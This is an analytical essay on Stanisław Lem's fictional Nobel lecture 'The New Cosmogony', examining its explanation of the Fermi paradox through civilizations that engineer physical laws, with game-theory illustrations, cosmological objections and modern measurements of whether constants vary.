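# Lem's "The New Cosmogony": the silence of the universe explained by engineered laws of physics

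## What is "The New Cosmogony", and which puzzle did Lem write it to solve?

"The New Cosmogony" is a short work of fiction by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), written as a Nobel Prize lecture. It is the last piece in *A Perfect Vacuum*, a collection Lem published in 1971 and Michael Kandel translated into English in 1979. The speaker, an invented physicist named Alfred Testa, theorizes that the laws of physics are partly the work of very old civilizations, the Players. In his theory, the Players could not talk to one another, and each reshaped the physics around it until one set of laws held everywhere. He explains the silence of the universe as a result of how the Players built it.

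Readers outside Poland know Lem mostly for *Solaris* (1961), a novel about scientists who study a living ocean but never understand it. The astronomer Ćirković writes in *Voice of the (SF) Master* (2021) that contact with other minds obsessed Lem from his first science fiction novel in 1951 to his last, *Fiasco*, in 1987. *A Perfect Vacuum* seems to leave that theme aside. Ćirković places it in a genre named after the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which consists of forewords to, and reviews of, books that do not exist. One piece reviews a novel written entirely in negations, and another reviews a treatise on culture as a mistake. "The New Cosmogony" is a speech rather than a review, but it is largely about another nonexistent book, also called *The New Cosmogony*, by Aristides Acheropoulos.

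In *Nova kosmogonie*, the Czech translation of Lem's fictional lecture, Acheropoulos is a Greek philosopher with a doctorate on the creation stories of ancient peoples. He finishes a first version of his book at thirty-three but finds no publisher. He goes on to work as a porter at the university where he earned his degree, then as a baker's assistant, then delivering water, and never mentions the book to anyone he knows. An English edition finally appears, badly translated and cut to about half its length, from a publisher that prints only science fiction. Testa reads it as a doctoral student in mathematics and cannot stop thinking about it. By the time he wins the Nobel Prize, he is much better known than Acheropoulos. One historian of science maintains that Acheropoulos wrote a semi-literary fantasy and did not believe it himself, and Testa uses his Nobel lecture to give Acheropoulos the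 credit.

So the idea reaches the reader at two removes from Lem. In *Hráč Stanisław Lem*, the Czech philosopher Josef Krob (2021) argues that Lem found the idea too wild to offer to scientists as a serious conjecture, so he gave it to invented people, whom he could then criticise. Testa repeatedly corrects Acheropoulos and has little patience with his own colleagues' guesses. Lem treats the whole collection the same way, opening it with a mock review of *A Perfect Vacuum* itself, whose reviewer finds fault with a preface that the real book does not have. Testa ends with a remark by his old teacher, who heard the theory out and said that it was perhaps not a theory at all but might be a plan, since humanity was setting out for the stars.

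A joke like that leaves open whether Lem took the idea seriously. His nonfiction is better evidence, because in it he had come close to the same idea under his own name while working on the same puzzle.

### The silence

The puzzle is now named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. If civilizations are common and many are far older than ours, we should see some sign of them, but we see none. Testa calls this the *silentium universi*, Latin for "the silence of the universe". He means the absence of both signals and astroengineering, which is construction on the scale of planets, stars or galaxies, large enough for astronomers to detect.

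The lecture's version runs like this. Biologists have shown that life arises readily from dead matter, and astronomers that planets are common, so every science concerned predicts an inhabited universe. Researchers first put the average distance between civilizations at fifty to a hundred light-years and later stretched it to a thousand. By the 1970s radio telescopes can pick up a signal from tens of thousands of light-years away. Seventeen years of continuous listening bring in nothing but noise. (Lem was projecting here: in 1971 only eleven years had passed since the American astronomer Frank Drake made the first such search, at Green Bank in West Virginia.)

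Acheropoulos accepts both sides of this conflict. The silence is a fact, and the theories can hardly all be false, since biochemistry, evolutionary biology, planetary science and astrophysics would all have to be wrong. He therefore thinks the interpretation that sets them against each other must change. To revise it, he turns to dates. Astronomers in the lecture put the universe at no less than 12 billion years old and the Sun at about 5 billion. The first stars are thus some 7 billion years older than the Sun, and the first civilizations may be that much older than ours. At its present rate of growth, humanity would be capable of astroengineering within a few thousand years. Nobody in the lecture's scientific world knows what a civilization might do with a million times longer, and the astrophysicists who consider the question conclude that such civilizations do not exist.

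Krob identifies a problem with the dates in Acheropoulos's argument. Heavier elements form inside stars, so the first generation of stars should have had no rocky planets and no material for living things. But he also cites TOI-561b, a rocky planet reported in January 2021, whose star is about 10 billion years old. This seems to be enough for the argument, which requires a head start of billions of years but not life around the first stars. A planet that old is about five billion years older than the Earth.

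### What Lem had already tried

Lem had already discussed this question as an essayist in *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise on the future of technology first published in Polish in 1964. The chapter is called "Civilizations in the Universe" in the English edition (Lem, 2013). His reason for asking is practical. He compares humanity to a Robinson Crusoe who wants to know what lies ahead of him and would learn more from the smoke of distant ships than from any amount of introspection.

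The chapter does not contain the Latin phrase. The nearest thing to it is "the silence of the stars", and what troubles Lem most is the absence of what the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky called "miracles". A miracle in this sense is a sight that astronomy cannot explain, as geology cannot explain a motorway. It need not be a message. A big city lights up the sky for miles without meaning to tell anyone anything, and a civilization that used the power of a whole star would give itself away in the same manner. Most of the scientists Lem had read thought this stage of development certain to arrive. By his reckoning, steady growth would bring human energy use to a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output by the year 4500. (The rate he prints, a third of a percent a year, is too low for that. It takes about 0.9 percent.)

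If one star in 150 has planets, a galaxy of 150 billion stars has about a billion planetary systems. If each produces a civilization that lasts as long as its sun, neighbours should be less than ten light-years apart. Drake's instruments could have detected a transmitter of terrestrial strength at that distance, but found none. The obvious explanation is that civilizations have shorter lifetimes. The number that exist at any one moment is proportional to their lifetime, but the distance between neighbours grows only as the cube root of the volume of space per civilization, so a hundredfold cut in lifetime increases the distance by a factor of less than five. A lifetime of 100 million years puts neighbours about fifty light-years apart, still close enough to make the silence surprising. To reach a thousand light-years, where silence would be unsurprising, the astronomers had to reduce the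 lifetime to less than 20,000 years.

Nobody had observed such a lifetime. Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist, proposed that it could end through the death of all life on a planet, the death of its higher forms only, mental or physical degeneration, or a loss of interest in science and technology. He gave self-destruction a 65 percent chance and estimated an average lifetime of 6,500 years. The 1971 lecture reduces this to a single line, in which von Hoerner says that the civilizations all committed suicide.

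Lem rejects von Hoerner's view that civilizations die early, for reasons he says have nothing to do with optimism. A statistical law has exceptions. Suppose that only a thousand out of a billion civilizations escape early death. Unlike a few very fast molecules in a lukewarm gas, which make no difference to the rest, even a few civilizations with hundreds of millions of years to spread would transform a galaxy, and we would see it. Lem also rejects the comparison with human mortality, because people become more likely to die as they grow old, whereas an old civilization has learned more and should be harder to destroy. He suspects that von Hoerner projected the fears of the atomic age onto the universe.

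The point about exceptions is good, but only if the surviving civilizations keep expanding. Von Hoerner and his colleagues assumed that they do, so it counts against them, but Lem does not assume this. He considers the possibility that civilizations are long-lived but extremely rare, and rejects it as contrary to what astronomers believe about planets and life. He chooses instead the view that they are common and long-lived, and that their explosive growth is a brief phase of under 20,000 years, after which they develop in different ways. In a note, he says that the version he considers most probable, and has used throughout the book, is that civilizations isolate themselves from the universe, so their activity is not visible at astronomical distances.

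### Seen, and taken for nature

Another thought in the chapter leads more directly to the lecture. Scientists follow Occam's razor, the rule against adding unnecessary hypotheses. Someone who finds stones in a symmetrical pattern on a beach may learn some hydrodynamics by asking how the tide arranged them, but will learn nothing by deciding that a passer-by did it for fun. Astronomers rightly treat odd galaxies the same way. But Lem sees that they might therefore have been looking at astroengineering for some time while the rules of their profession obliged them to call it nature. In a part of the chapter dated 1966, he adds that this kind of "camouflage" could arise by accident, because a civilization working with the energies of stars has no reason to make its products look artificial to us. Two years later he built a novel on that uncertainty, *His Master's Voice*, which Ćirković considers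 perhaps the best ever written about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In it, scientists struggle to interpret a signal from space and cannot rule out that it is a natural process.

In the section called "Votum Separatum", a judge's term for a dissenting opinion, Lem sets the razor aside and gives his personal view. He thinks we see no intelligence in space because it does not behave as we expect, just as someone who believes that all trees are conifers will find no trees in an oak wood. On a planet too violent to tame, minds might remake their own bodies and leave their surroundings alone, and we would not recognise that as a technology. He admits that no facts support this. Before reaching this view, he lists what scientists demand of the order of nature, including that it hold across the whole universe and that its laws not change with time, and he calls these demands postulates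 rather than revealed truths. The 1971 lecture drops the second demand and treats the first as something the Players had to bring about.

The closest forerunner comes some 220 pages later, in a section on "Cosmogonic Engineering". Most of it concerns artificial worlds that a civilization might build inside nature, sealed off so completely that no signal from the universe outside could reach the inhabitants, who would never suspect a maker. Midway through, Lem mentions a bolder idea, taking charge of the evolution of the universe itself as "a steersman of the Great Cosmogony". He asks where the energy would come from, and whether it could be done by regulation instead of brute force. On whether the idea is impossible, he writes, "Maybe it is, but it is certainly also interesting," then chooses not to pursue it and returns to the smaller worlds.

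Seven years after the *Summa* first appeared, Lem returned to the idea and kept its image. Testa suggests that the first civilizations may have handed their work over to enormous automata, which he calls the helmsmen of cosmogony in the Czech text. This makes Krob's reading of the frame seem right and suggests a more specific motive. In the *Summa*, Lem calls piling up unnecessary hypotheses a cardinal sin of science fiction and promises to stick to facts and their scientific interpretation. A universe run by invisible engineers badly breaks that promise. He was free to publish the idea as fiction, and he jokingly placed Acheropoulos's book in a science fiction series.

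In the *Summa*, Lem asked why astronomers find only natural things in the sky. Acheropoulos disputes the premise, replying that they see the results of artifice wherever they look. If "artificial" means anything a mind has shaped, then the whole visible universe is artificial by now, and nobody can separate the original part from the altered one. He rejects the usual choice between a world that God created and one that nobody made. In his view, nobody created the universe, but beings born inside it have remade it.

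Lem prepares the reader for this with two examples about bacteria. Early in the lecture, Testa recalls that physicists used to dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that living beings affect the cosmos no more than bacteria on the cogs of a watch affect how it runs. Later he borrows an example from Acheropoulos, in which bacteria grow on agar, a jelly used in laboratories. At first anyone can tell the colonies from the jelly. But the colonies feed on it and excrete into it, changing its acidity and texture, until there is no untouched agar left to compare them with.

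Lem has Acheropoulos argue that only a young civilization needs machines. For one that is billions of years old, the laws of physics do the work that machines do for us, and those laws are still under construction. This is his answer to the objection that we know what artificial things look like and see no colossal machines in the sky. He thinks people learn by copying nature, and so mistake nature for the limit of what anyone could achieve.

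## How could civilizations that cannot communicate settle on one physics?

Acheropoulos begins with a universe that had no single physics. Lem has him compare it to a honeycomb in which each cell had settled into laws different from those of its neighbors. Civilizations could not have arisen without some order, but the order did not have to be the same everywhere. Life began in only a few cells, far apart, and Acheropoulos divides what happened next into three phases.

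In the first phase, each civilization sees nobody and may well conclude that it is alone. As its power and knowledge grow, it makes its surroundings more stable over an ever wider region. After a very long time, it runs into things at the edge of that region that are a neighbour's work rather than raw nature. The two civilizations' physics come into contact this way, but the civilizations themselves never meet.

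In the second phase, the two sets of laws meet. They grew out of different starting conditions and cannot overlap, so matter at the boundary annihilates or changes form, releasing huge amounts of energy. For ages each civilization mistakes this for the resistance of nature. They discover the truth independently and at different times, and they cannot negotiate, because nobody can send information from a region with one physics into a region with another. Acheropoulos supposes that the collisions destroyed some of them. The survivors need not have meant any harm, because no common physics could have suited every starting position, and chance had decided who began in a good one.

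The third phase, which is still going on, starts when the civilizations stop working against one another. Each decides separately to change its laws in the way that does the most good and the least damage overall. Because they face the same strategic situation, they all make the same choice. Acheropoulos insists that the uniform strategy produced the uniform physics, not the other way round. Testa sums this up in Latin as *Id fecit universum cui prodest*, roughly "whoever profits from the universe made it", a play on an old legal maxim about crimes.

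Lem illustrates the idea with bacteria on agar and ships in a storm. The bacterial colonies never have to touch, because they affect one another through osmosis, diffusion and changes in acidity. The altered agar then gives rise to new strains that would never have appeared on the original, and a new game gradually replaces the old one. In the storm, the ships' crews pour oil on the rough sea without arranging it beforehand, and everyone ends up in calmer water.

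Both images make the convergence look easier than it is. A crew gains by pouring oil whatever the other crews do, and one ship's oil works beside another's because there is only one kind of calm sea. Acidity evens out across a dish because the same chemistry holds throughout it. The Players have neither advantage. Many universes might be peaceful, but the Players get peace only if they all pick the same one.

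### Changing the laws from inside

Testa points out that when a civilization changes the laws of physics, it also changes itself, because its members and machines obey those laws. He thinks the Players knew this danger and built physics in layers to avoid it. Each level of reality has what he calls a limited sovereignty, so a change in the laws of one level need not upset the levels above it. In his example, mechanics would still hold if elementary particles lost their quantum properties. The Players can therefore alter physics bit by bit.

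Something like this is true of real physics. Sound waves obey much the same equation in any gas, and engineers design bridges without a theory of quarks. But Testa's example goes too far. Newton's laws do not include quantum effects, but solid objects depend on those effects. Under classical physics, an electron would radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second, so there would be no atoms. Layering preserves the form of the higher laws when the lower ones change, but it may not preserve the things that obey those laws, including the Players.

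Testa admits that such difficulties make the simple three-phase story very unlikely. One of his invented colleagues, Ronald Schuer, argues that the more thoroughly the Players transform the universe, the more of their own past they destroy, which he calls the guillotining of memory. In his version, the Players eventually forget what came before them and relax a law that had been holding back the growth of life. Crowds of immature civilizations then join the Game too early, and it collapses. After aeons of chaos, new Players start again, so it makes no sense to ask how the universe began. Testa presents this as the boldest of the current guesses, but he ends with a related idea, describing the laws of nature as a memory of the Game that reaches further back than the memory of any single Player.

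The Players may not be alive. Testa imagines automata taking over the Game, and these may have outlived their makers. Other Players might be products of artificial evolution. He does not think this matters to the theory, since a military historian can study the logic of a campaign without knowing the generals' private morals. Two Players may resemble each other no more than a person resembles the machine he plays at chess. Testa criticises Acheropoulos for trying to imagine himself in the Players' place without any data about their psychology.

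That restriction is sensible, but if the Players share no biology, culture or values, only the strategic logic of their situation can lead them to choose the same physics.

### Would they choose the same laws?

*Game, Set, Lem*, a book chapter on the use of game theory in the study of literature, defines game theory as a theory of decisions by more than one agent where the outcomes depend at least partly on one another. Lem says that the Players follow minimax, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about this rule in 1928, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Players have just discovered how much they have to gain from one another's restraint, so minimax is an odd rule for them to adopt. Testa's gloss, that they maximise the common benefit and minimise the damage, describes what they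 want but does not tell them how to get it.

Lem gives no payoffs, so these numbers are only illustrative. Two neighbouring civilizations must each choose law-set A or law-set B. The first lives under A and the second under B. If both choose the same set, the civilization that already lives under it gets 3, because it has less to rebuild, and the other gets 2. If they choose different sets, both get 0. This is a coordination game, in which each side does best when their choices match. Each cell of the table lists the first civilization's payoff first.

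| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Minimax doesn't favour either choice, because the worst outcome of both is a clash. A civilization can do a little better by choosing at random. If it picks its own set with probability 0.4, it averages 1.2 whatever its neighbour does, because 0.4 × 3 and 0.6 × 2 both equal 1.2. No other probability guarantees as high an average. But if both civilizations use this strategy, they match on A 24 percent of the time, match on B another 24 percent, and clash the remaining 52 percent.

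Each civilization gains little from knowing that the other reasons exactly as it does. They clash if both insist on their own set of laws or if both give way. The best rule both can follow is for each to toss a coin, which gives each of them 1.25 on average and still produces a clash half the time.

If there is also a neutral set C, worth 2.5 to each civilization if both adopt it, two civilizations that reason identically can select it, because the rule "take C", unlike "take your own", gives both the same laws. Each then gets twice what the coin toss gave. Minimax reasoning still does not lead to this solution, since choosing C also risks a clash. The cautious player is now worse off, because its safest strategy spreads the choice over three sets and guarantees only 0.81. Two such players clash 68 percent of the time.

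Lem therefore has to replace minimax with two assumptions: the Players share a logic and know that they share it, and one choice stands out. If two neutral sets had equal value and nothing distinguished them, the Players would again have to choose at random.

The economist Thomas Schelling described choices of this kind, now known as focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They had a city and a clock in common, but the Players share nothing comparable, so their focal point would have to follow from the Game itself. Lem's candidate is the set of laws under which no Player can ever gain an advantage over the others. Testa explains the speed of light, the expansion of the universe and the one-way direction of time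 as parts of it, but he does not show that only one set of laws fits that description.

The shared logic is closer to what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. The entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, includes his example of twenty players who cannot communicate. If only one player asks for a billion dollars, that player gets it, but if two or more ask, nobody gets anything. Each player should assume that the others are reasoning the same way, and ask with a probability of one in twenty. This is the best rule they can share, but exactly one player will ask only about 38 percent of the time. The philosopher Gary Drescher's version, according to the entry, depends on agents being similar enough for each to guess the other's choice from its own.

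Acheropoulos assumes a similarity of this kind. He holds that different physics can give rise to the same type of logic, since he cannot otherwise explain how the Players converged. Testa finds a grain of truth in this but says the matter is much more complicated, and later in the lecture he reports a proof that no logic holds in all the universes anyone could construct. The proof does not quite refute the argument, because the Players need only share a logic with one another. But the lecture gives no reason to expect that minds from different cells of the honeycomb would share one.

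Trial and error is a less demanding way to converge. Suppose two neighbours toss coins, see whether they still clash, and toss again until they match. The chance that they are still clashing after ten rounds is about one in a thousand, and they have billions of years. They need neither a set C nor any insight into each other's reasoning. If twenty civilizations must all match at once, the chance of success is only about one in 500,000 per round, although groups of neighbours might settle their differences first. The method requires each side to notice when the clash has stopped, so something has to cross the boundary between them.

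### What crosses the boundary

Krob considers this the most serious inconsistency in Lem's text. He argues that once the Players understood they were damaging one another, we could reasonably expect them to try to talk. Lem rules this out by saying that no information can pass between regions with different physics, but he does not explain how such regions can then collide. Krob concludes that Lem would need a very peculiar concept of information, in which it cannot pass between regions even when they can come into destructive physical contact.

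The lecture itself allows a reply. In describing the later stages of the Game, Testa says only that the Players have made *semantic* contact, meaning the exchange of messages, impossible. An ordinary message needs a carrier, such as light, that survives crossing the border. If nothing from one side can exist on the other, everything arrives as heat. A neighbour can still learn from an explosion at the border that something is there and roughly where it is, even though the explosion is not a message. Similarly, each bacterial colony responds to the acidity that the others produce, though none of them is signalling.

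The reply works only up to a point. A civilization that can move its border back and forth could do so in a rhythm, as prisoners tap on a cell wall, and the rhythm would get through even if the carrier of an ordinary signal could not cross. It could tap out the prime numbers, which the neighbour would recognise if it shared the same logic. Acheropoulos assumes this shared logic to explain how the Players converge without talking, but it would also help them to talk.

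Lem would do better to drop the absolute ban on contact across a border and say that such contact was slow, crude and resource-intensive. That would allow trial and error but make a treaty very hard to negotiate, which is all the second phase requires.

It is also unclear which laws would govern the collision. Lem writes of energy released where two physics meet, but energy is defined only within a set of laws. If one law covers both sides of the border, then the universe had a single physics all along, and the cells differed only in state, as ice differs from water. Krob mentions that some cosmological models allow a physically uneven universe. In the best-known ones, separate regions or "bubbles" have different constants, but a single underlying theory holds throughout. The Players could then have changed the state of their region without changing the deepest laws. This is a smaller claim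 than Acheropoulos makes, but it is easier to make sense of.

### The supposed relics

Acheropoulos believes traces of the second phase are still visible. The first is the cosmic background radiation, a faint microwave glow from every direction. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected it in 1964, seven years before Lem published the piece. Astronomers interpret it as the afterglow of the hot early universe, but Acheropoulos interprets it as what remains of the collisions.

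The dates count against Lem's account. The cosmic background radiation was released when the universe was about 380,000 years old, and the first stars probably formed when it was 100 to 200 million years old. Civilizations would have come later still. On Earth, the first radio telescopes were built about four and a half billion years after the planet formed. Krob makes the same objection with rougher figures, a million years for the radiation and a billion for the first protogalaxies, and says that accepting Lem's account would probably mean abandoning the standard model of cosmology.

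These dates assume constant laws, which Acheropoulos denies. But he can hardly reject them for that reason when his own argument relies on the astronomers' ages for the universe and the Sun. The radiation also seems too uniform to fit his account. Around 1990, the COBE satellite showed that it has the almost perfect spectrum of a body at a single temperature, now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. After correction for our own motion, that temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000. Eruptions along scattered borders, at many different times, should have left a patchier glow and a mixture of temperatures.

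Acheropoulos's other relic is the quasar, a tiny, extremely bright source at the centre of a distant galaxy. The power of quasars was still a puzzle in 1971, and he thought that no known process could release so much energy in so small a space. He believed they were the last battles of the second phase, seen by light that left them five or six billion years ago. Testa drops this claim in the lecture, saying that the evidence did not support it and that quasars are a different kind of phenomenon.

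Astronomers now explain quasars by gas falling into black holes with millions or billions of times the mass of the Sun. The gas heats up as it spirals in and can turn about a tenth of its mass into energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium converts less than one percent. Some quasars were already shining when the universe was about 700 million years old, and we see others as they were less than a billion years ago, so they don't fit a single period of battles.

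The last question is whether rocky planets formed early enough for the Players to evolve on them. The first stars, as Krob pointed out, lacked the material for such planets, but later stars had it surprisingly early. Besides the 10-billion-year-old TOI-561b, there are five known planets smaller than the Earth around Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old. None of these planets is a promising home. TOI-561b orbits its star in under eleven hours and is probably hot enough to melt rock, and the planets of Kepler-444 all orbit in less than ten days. But they show that the material for rocky planets existed by then, and cooler ones may have formed at the same time.

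If intelligence took as long to develop on such a planet as it did here, the first civilizations would have appeared six or seven billion years ago. That leaves time for a Game, but a shorter one than Acheropoulos imagined. He puts the second phase five or six billion years ago, so the first phase, in which each civilization slowly spreads until it reaches its neighbours, could have lasted only one or two billion years.

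Testa thinks that we can reconstruct the Game only as far back as the Players have acted more or less as they do now, and that any earlier change of strategy hides what came before it. He gives up on learning anything definite about the original universe, and his theory covers only the latest phase of the Game.

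## Why would the makers of physical law stay silent, and could we detect their work?

By the latest phase of the Game, the Players share one physics and want to keep it. New planets and civilizations still form, however, and a newcomer might become strong enough to disrupt that shared physics. Testa thinks that physical laws that stop anyone from gaining an advantage guard against this better than decrees, surveillance or threats of punishment, and he derives three familiar features of the universe from that aim.

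### Expansion, light and time

If civilizations keep appearing in a universe of fixed size, they crowd together. Lem's Testa argues that the distance between them can stay constant only if space expands.

Expansion would not be enough if influence could travel at any speed. Testa imagines a physics in which speed rises in proportion to the energy spent. A Player with five times the energy of the others could learn of their actions five times faster and strike with a fivefold advantage, so every Player would have to compete for energy. In the real universe, no amount of energy pushes anything past the speed of light, so this competition is pointless.

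Testa explains the one-way direction of time in a similar way. A Player who could reverse time could cancel any move its rivals made. Krob adds that one-way time also prevents anyone from going back to alter the settings once the Players have tuned them.

Distance and the light barrier also make conversation useless. By the time news of another Player arrives, the tactics it describes are out of date, so Players cannot use it to build an alliance or a conspiracy. The only sign that the Players agree is the uniform physics.

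Acheropoulos expects a critic to object that the effort was out of proportion. Societies billions of years old, the critic would say, would surely have outgrown aggression without laws to prevent it, and making those laws took more energy than a million galaxies could supply. Acheropoulos replies that the Players needed the laws at the start, when only a single strategy could save much of the universe from blind catastrophe.

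The expansion of the universe separates civilizations less than Testa's argument requires. At today's rate, the volume of space grows by about a quarter every billion years, but the growth happens between clusters of galaxies. Gravity holds the stars of a galaxy together, so if a thousand new civilizations arise in the Milky Way, civilizations there will be closer together than before. Some neighbouring galaxies are even approaching ours. Ben Nour, a fictional colleague of Testa's, suggests that a Player may live in Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light-years away and coming towards us at about 110 kilometres per second.

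Testa puts the Players billions of parsecs apart, which means at least three billion light-years. The expansion of the universe separates them at that distance, and more effectively than Lem could have known, because astronomers discovered only in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating. Because of this acceleration, a signal sent today from more than about 17 billion light-years away will never reach us.

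The argument about stale news also depends on these distances. Testa thinks the Players have kept their present silence for at least 100 million years. News from Andromeda would be only 2.5 million years old, and news from within our own galaxy at most about 100,000, so it could easily describe a policy still in force. News from three billion light-years away would arrive far too late. But a change in physics, if it spreads no faster than light, would arrive just as late, so the Players could not keep their laws uniform by watching one another. Each would have to work out the next move alone and make it on schedule. They do have a common clock, because the background radiation cools at the same rate everywhere.

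The light barrier stops a Player with more resources from striking much faster, but not from striking harder. Giving a projectile five times the energy raises its speed only from 90 to about 99 percent of the speed of light. The barrier also leaves the victim little warning. A projectile launched from 100 light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light arrives one year after the light of its launch. A Player that fears attack therefore has a reason to strike first. The same fear underlies the dark forest hypothesis, the idea that civilizations hide because any that is noticed may be destroyed.

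Testa's account of time is the weakest of the three. The first civilizations had to evolve, remember and plan before they could rebuild anything, which requires time to have a direction already, so the Players could at most have strengthened that direction. Testa guesses that they made disorder grow too steeply, as if they were in a hurry. But a steeper growth of disorder doesn't protect the past. In relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also arrange to send them into the past, so the light barrier already provides much of the protection that Testa attributes to time.

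### Two laws and a pack of cards

The first of Acheropoulos's two laws about the silence is that no less advanced civilization can discover the Players, because their activity is the cosmic background and so doesn't stand out from it.

The second is that the Players send younger civilizations no help. To write a useful message, they would have to know the recipient's situation, and the light barrier prevents that. Someone looking at the Earth from Andromeda today would see it as it was long before modern humans existed. From a billion parsecs away, the only visible life would be microbes.

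The Players could still broadcast to nobody in particular, but Acheropoulos thinks this would do more harm than good. He tests the idea with two sets of cards, one listing the latest discoveries of the 1960s and the other listing dates from 1860 to 1960. He draws a card from each set and imagines the discovery arriving on that date. Relativity would have been incomprehensible in 1860, laser theory useless in 1878, and the theory of atomic energy dangerous in 1939. He concludes that the Players keep quiet out of goodwill.

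The experiment is a fair warning against sending out technical secrets at random, but a sensible sender could begin with mathematics or announce only that it exists. Recipients who don't understand a message at first could also come to understand it later. Readers in 1860 would have needed only about half a century to make sense of relativity.

Testa objects instead that the argument assumes civilizations become kinder as they advance, which nothing in the Game implies. He argues that either the silence follows from the structure of the Game or we should doubt that there is a Game. Acheropoulos knew that his moral explanation was weak and added others, but Testa says that many weak hypotheses can't replace one convincing one.

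Testa believes the Players tell outsiders nothing about their work, or even that a Game exists, because they want no conflicts or interference before they finish. He thinks they are now working mainly on the physics of elementary particles, where they have loosened laws that were already fixed and are revising them.

This is better than goodwill, since it relies on the Players' interests. But it is not clear that silence serves those interests. Testa says that if physicists put 10<sup>19</sup> times more energy into studying particles, their experiments would begin to deform the laws they were meant to discover. At a growth rate of one percent a year, they would reach that level in about 4,400 years. A newcomer that had never heard of the Game would get there anyway and start damaging the Players' work by accident, so warning it would seem wiser than staying silent.

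Another invented colleague, John Command, suggests that the Players introduced Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and momentum, so that no outsider could tamper with physics. This idea would suit the Players better, but if such a safeguard works, they have less need to keep the Game secret.

### The civilizations in between

Strategic silence explains why the Players say nothing, but not why we hear nothing from anyone else. Testa insists that new civilizations keep appearing, and according to the lecture, one like ours needs only a few thousand years to reach astroengineering. A civilization at that stage has no part in the Game and no secret to protect. If it were in our galaxy, the light barrier would delay its signals by at most 100,000 years, and we could notice its engineering without communicating with it.

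*Re: Great Filter, Low Profile, Cryptocosmology* (Porter, 1996), part of an early online discussion of the story, describes the visible cosmos as a buffer zone between the first civilizations, with the isolation of latecomers as a side effect. Testa would not call the isolation a side effect, because he derives expansion from the need to control newcomers. Either way, a buffer between latecomers and Players would not hide latecomers from one another.

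Lem proposed a possible answer in *Votum separatum*, the dissenting section of the *Summa*. He suggested that there are countless types of intelligence, all caught up in their own planetary affairs, which would explain why few of them contact us. But his own objection to von Hoerner applies here too, since a few exceptions would be enough to transform a galaxy.

His other answer was that explosive growth is brief. If civilizations are visible only during that phase, neighbours would be roughly a thousand light-years apart, but the radio telescopes in the lecture can detect signals from much further away. At that spacing, about 300 civilizations would lie within 10,000 light-years of us, and the search would have to have missed all of them in seventeen years of listening. That is possible if most of them never transmit, but then the silence is due to their habits rather than to the Players.

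The lecture's best answer is Schuer's theory, in which the growth of disorder is the law that holds back life until the Players relax it. Young civilizations would then be rare, which closes the gap but undermines Acheropoulos's starting point. He trusted the biologists and astronomers who say that life should be common. If the Players have made it rare, those scientists are wrong about our universe, and the silence has the ordinary explanation that hardly anyone is there.

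### Boltzmann's constant

Testa gets round the first law by comparing the background with its own past, since we can't pick out the Players' work against the background if it is the background. Testa predicts that Boltzmann's constant will fall, along with other constants, until it reaches a value the Players need for some unknown purpose. The lecture mentions a popular writer who tries to explain the changes in Boltzmann's constant, so physicists in Lem's fiction may already have measured them. It is odd that Players so anxious to stay hidden would leave such a clue.

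Boltzmann's constant, written *k*, converts temperature into energy. A gas particle at temperature *T* has an average energy of motion of 3/2 *kT*. The constant also appears in the formula for entropy, the measure of disorder: *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same to us.

If Boltzmann's constant, *k*, halved overnight, we could double the numbers on every thermometer and everything would be as before, because the laws of physics contain temperature only in the product *kT*. Water would boil at the same energy per molecule. The change would not produce the slower growth of disorder that Testa wants, because *W* counts microscopic arrangements and *k* only sets the unit in which we report the count.

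In 1971 physicists still had to measure the Boltzmann constant, *k*, because they defined the kelvin by the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, water and vapour exist together. If the measured value had fallen year after year, it would have meant that water had changed relative to the standards for mass, length and time. In 2019 metrologists fixed *k* at exactly 1.380649 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, so no experiment can now find it changing. The same change in water would instead appear as a shift in the temperature of its triple point.

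To look for the Players, we need dimensionless constants. These are pure numbers, so a change in one can't be an effect of the units. The best studied is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and so the sizes of atoms and the colours of light they absorb. Another is the proton's mass divided by the electron's, about 1,836.

### Have the constants changed?

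Atomic clocks provide the tightest limits today on change in the fine-structure constant. An ytterbium ion has two very sharp frequencies that respond differently to this constant. If the constant changed by one part in a billion, their ratio would change by about seven parts in a billion. Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, measured this ratio in a single ion and combined the result with about ten years of measurements from Germany's national metrology institute. They found a drift in the constant of 2.4 ± 2.7 parts in 10<sup>19</sup> per year, consistent with zero. The German data alone give a slightly tighter 1.8 ± 2.5, but a drift would be convincing only if independent clocks agreed on it.

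Physicists know the constant itself much less precisely. *Atomic Quantum Technologies for Quantum Matter and Fundamental Physics Applications* (2024) gives its value to about two parts in ten billion. The drift limit can be a billion times tighter because physicists only need to check whether the ratio changes from year to year.

Limits on other constants are looser. *Varying fundamental constants cosmography* (Martins 2025) combines fourteen clock comparisons. Converted to a yearly rate, its result for the proton-to-electron mass ratio is a fall of 3 ± 4 parts in 10<sup>17</sup>. For a third pure number, which describes the proton's magnetism, the result is a fall of about 6 ± 3 parts in 10<sup>17</sup> per year. A real change would fit Testa's hypothesis, but this result is less than two standard errors from zero, and Martins does not count it as significant.

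Clocks based on an atomic nucleus may soon do better. *The ²²⁹Th Isomer* (2026) discusses a transition in thorium that could be about 10,000 times more sensitive to the fine-structure constant than ordinary clock transitions. *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (2026) describes a working clock of this kind. It is already 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive than atomic clocks were to quantities that govern the forces inside nuclei, although it was used to search for oscillations rather than a slow drift.

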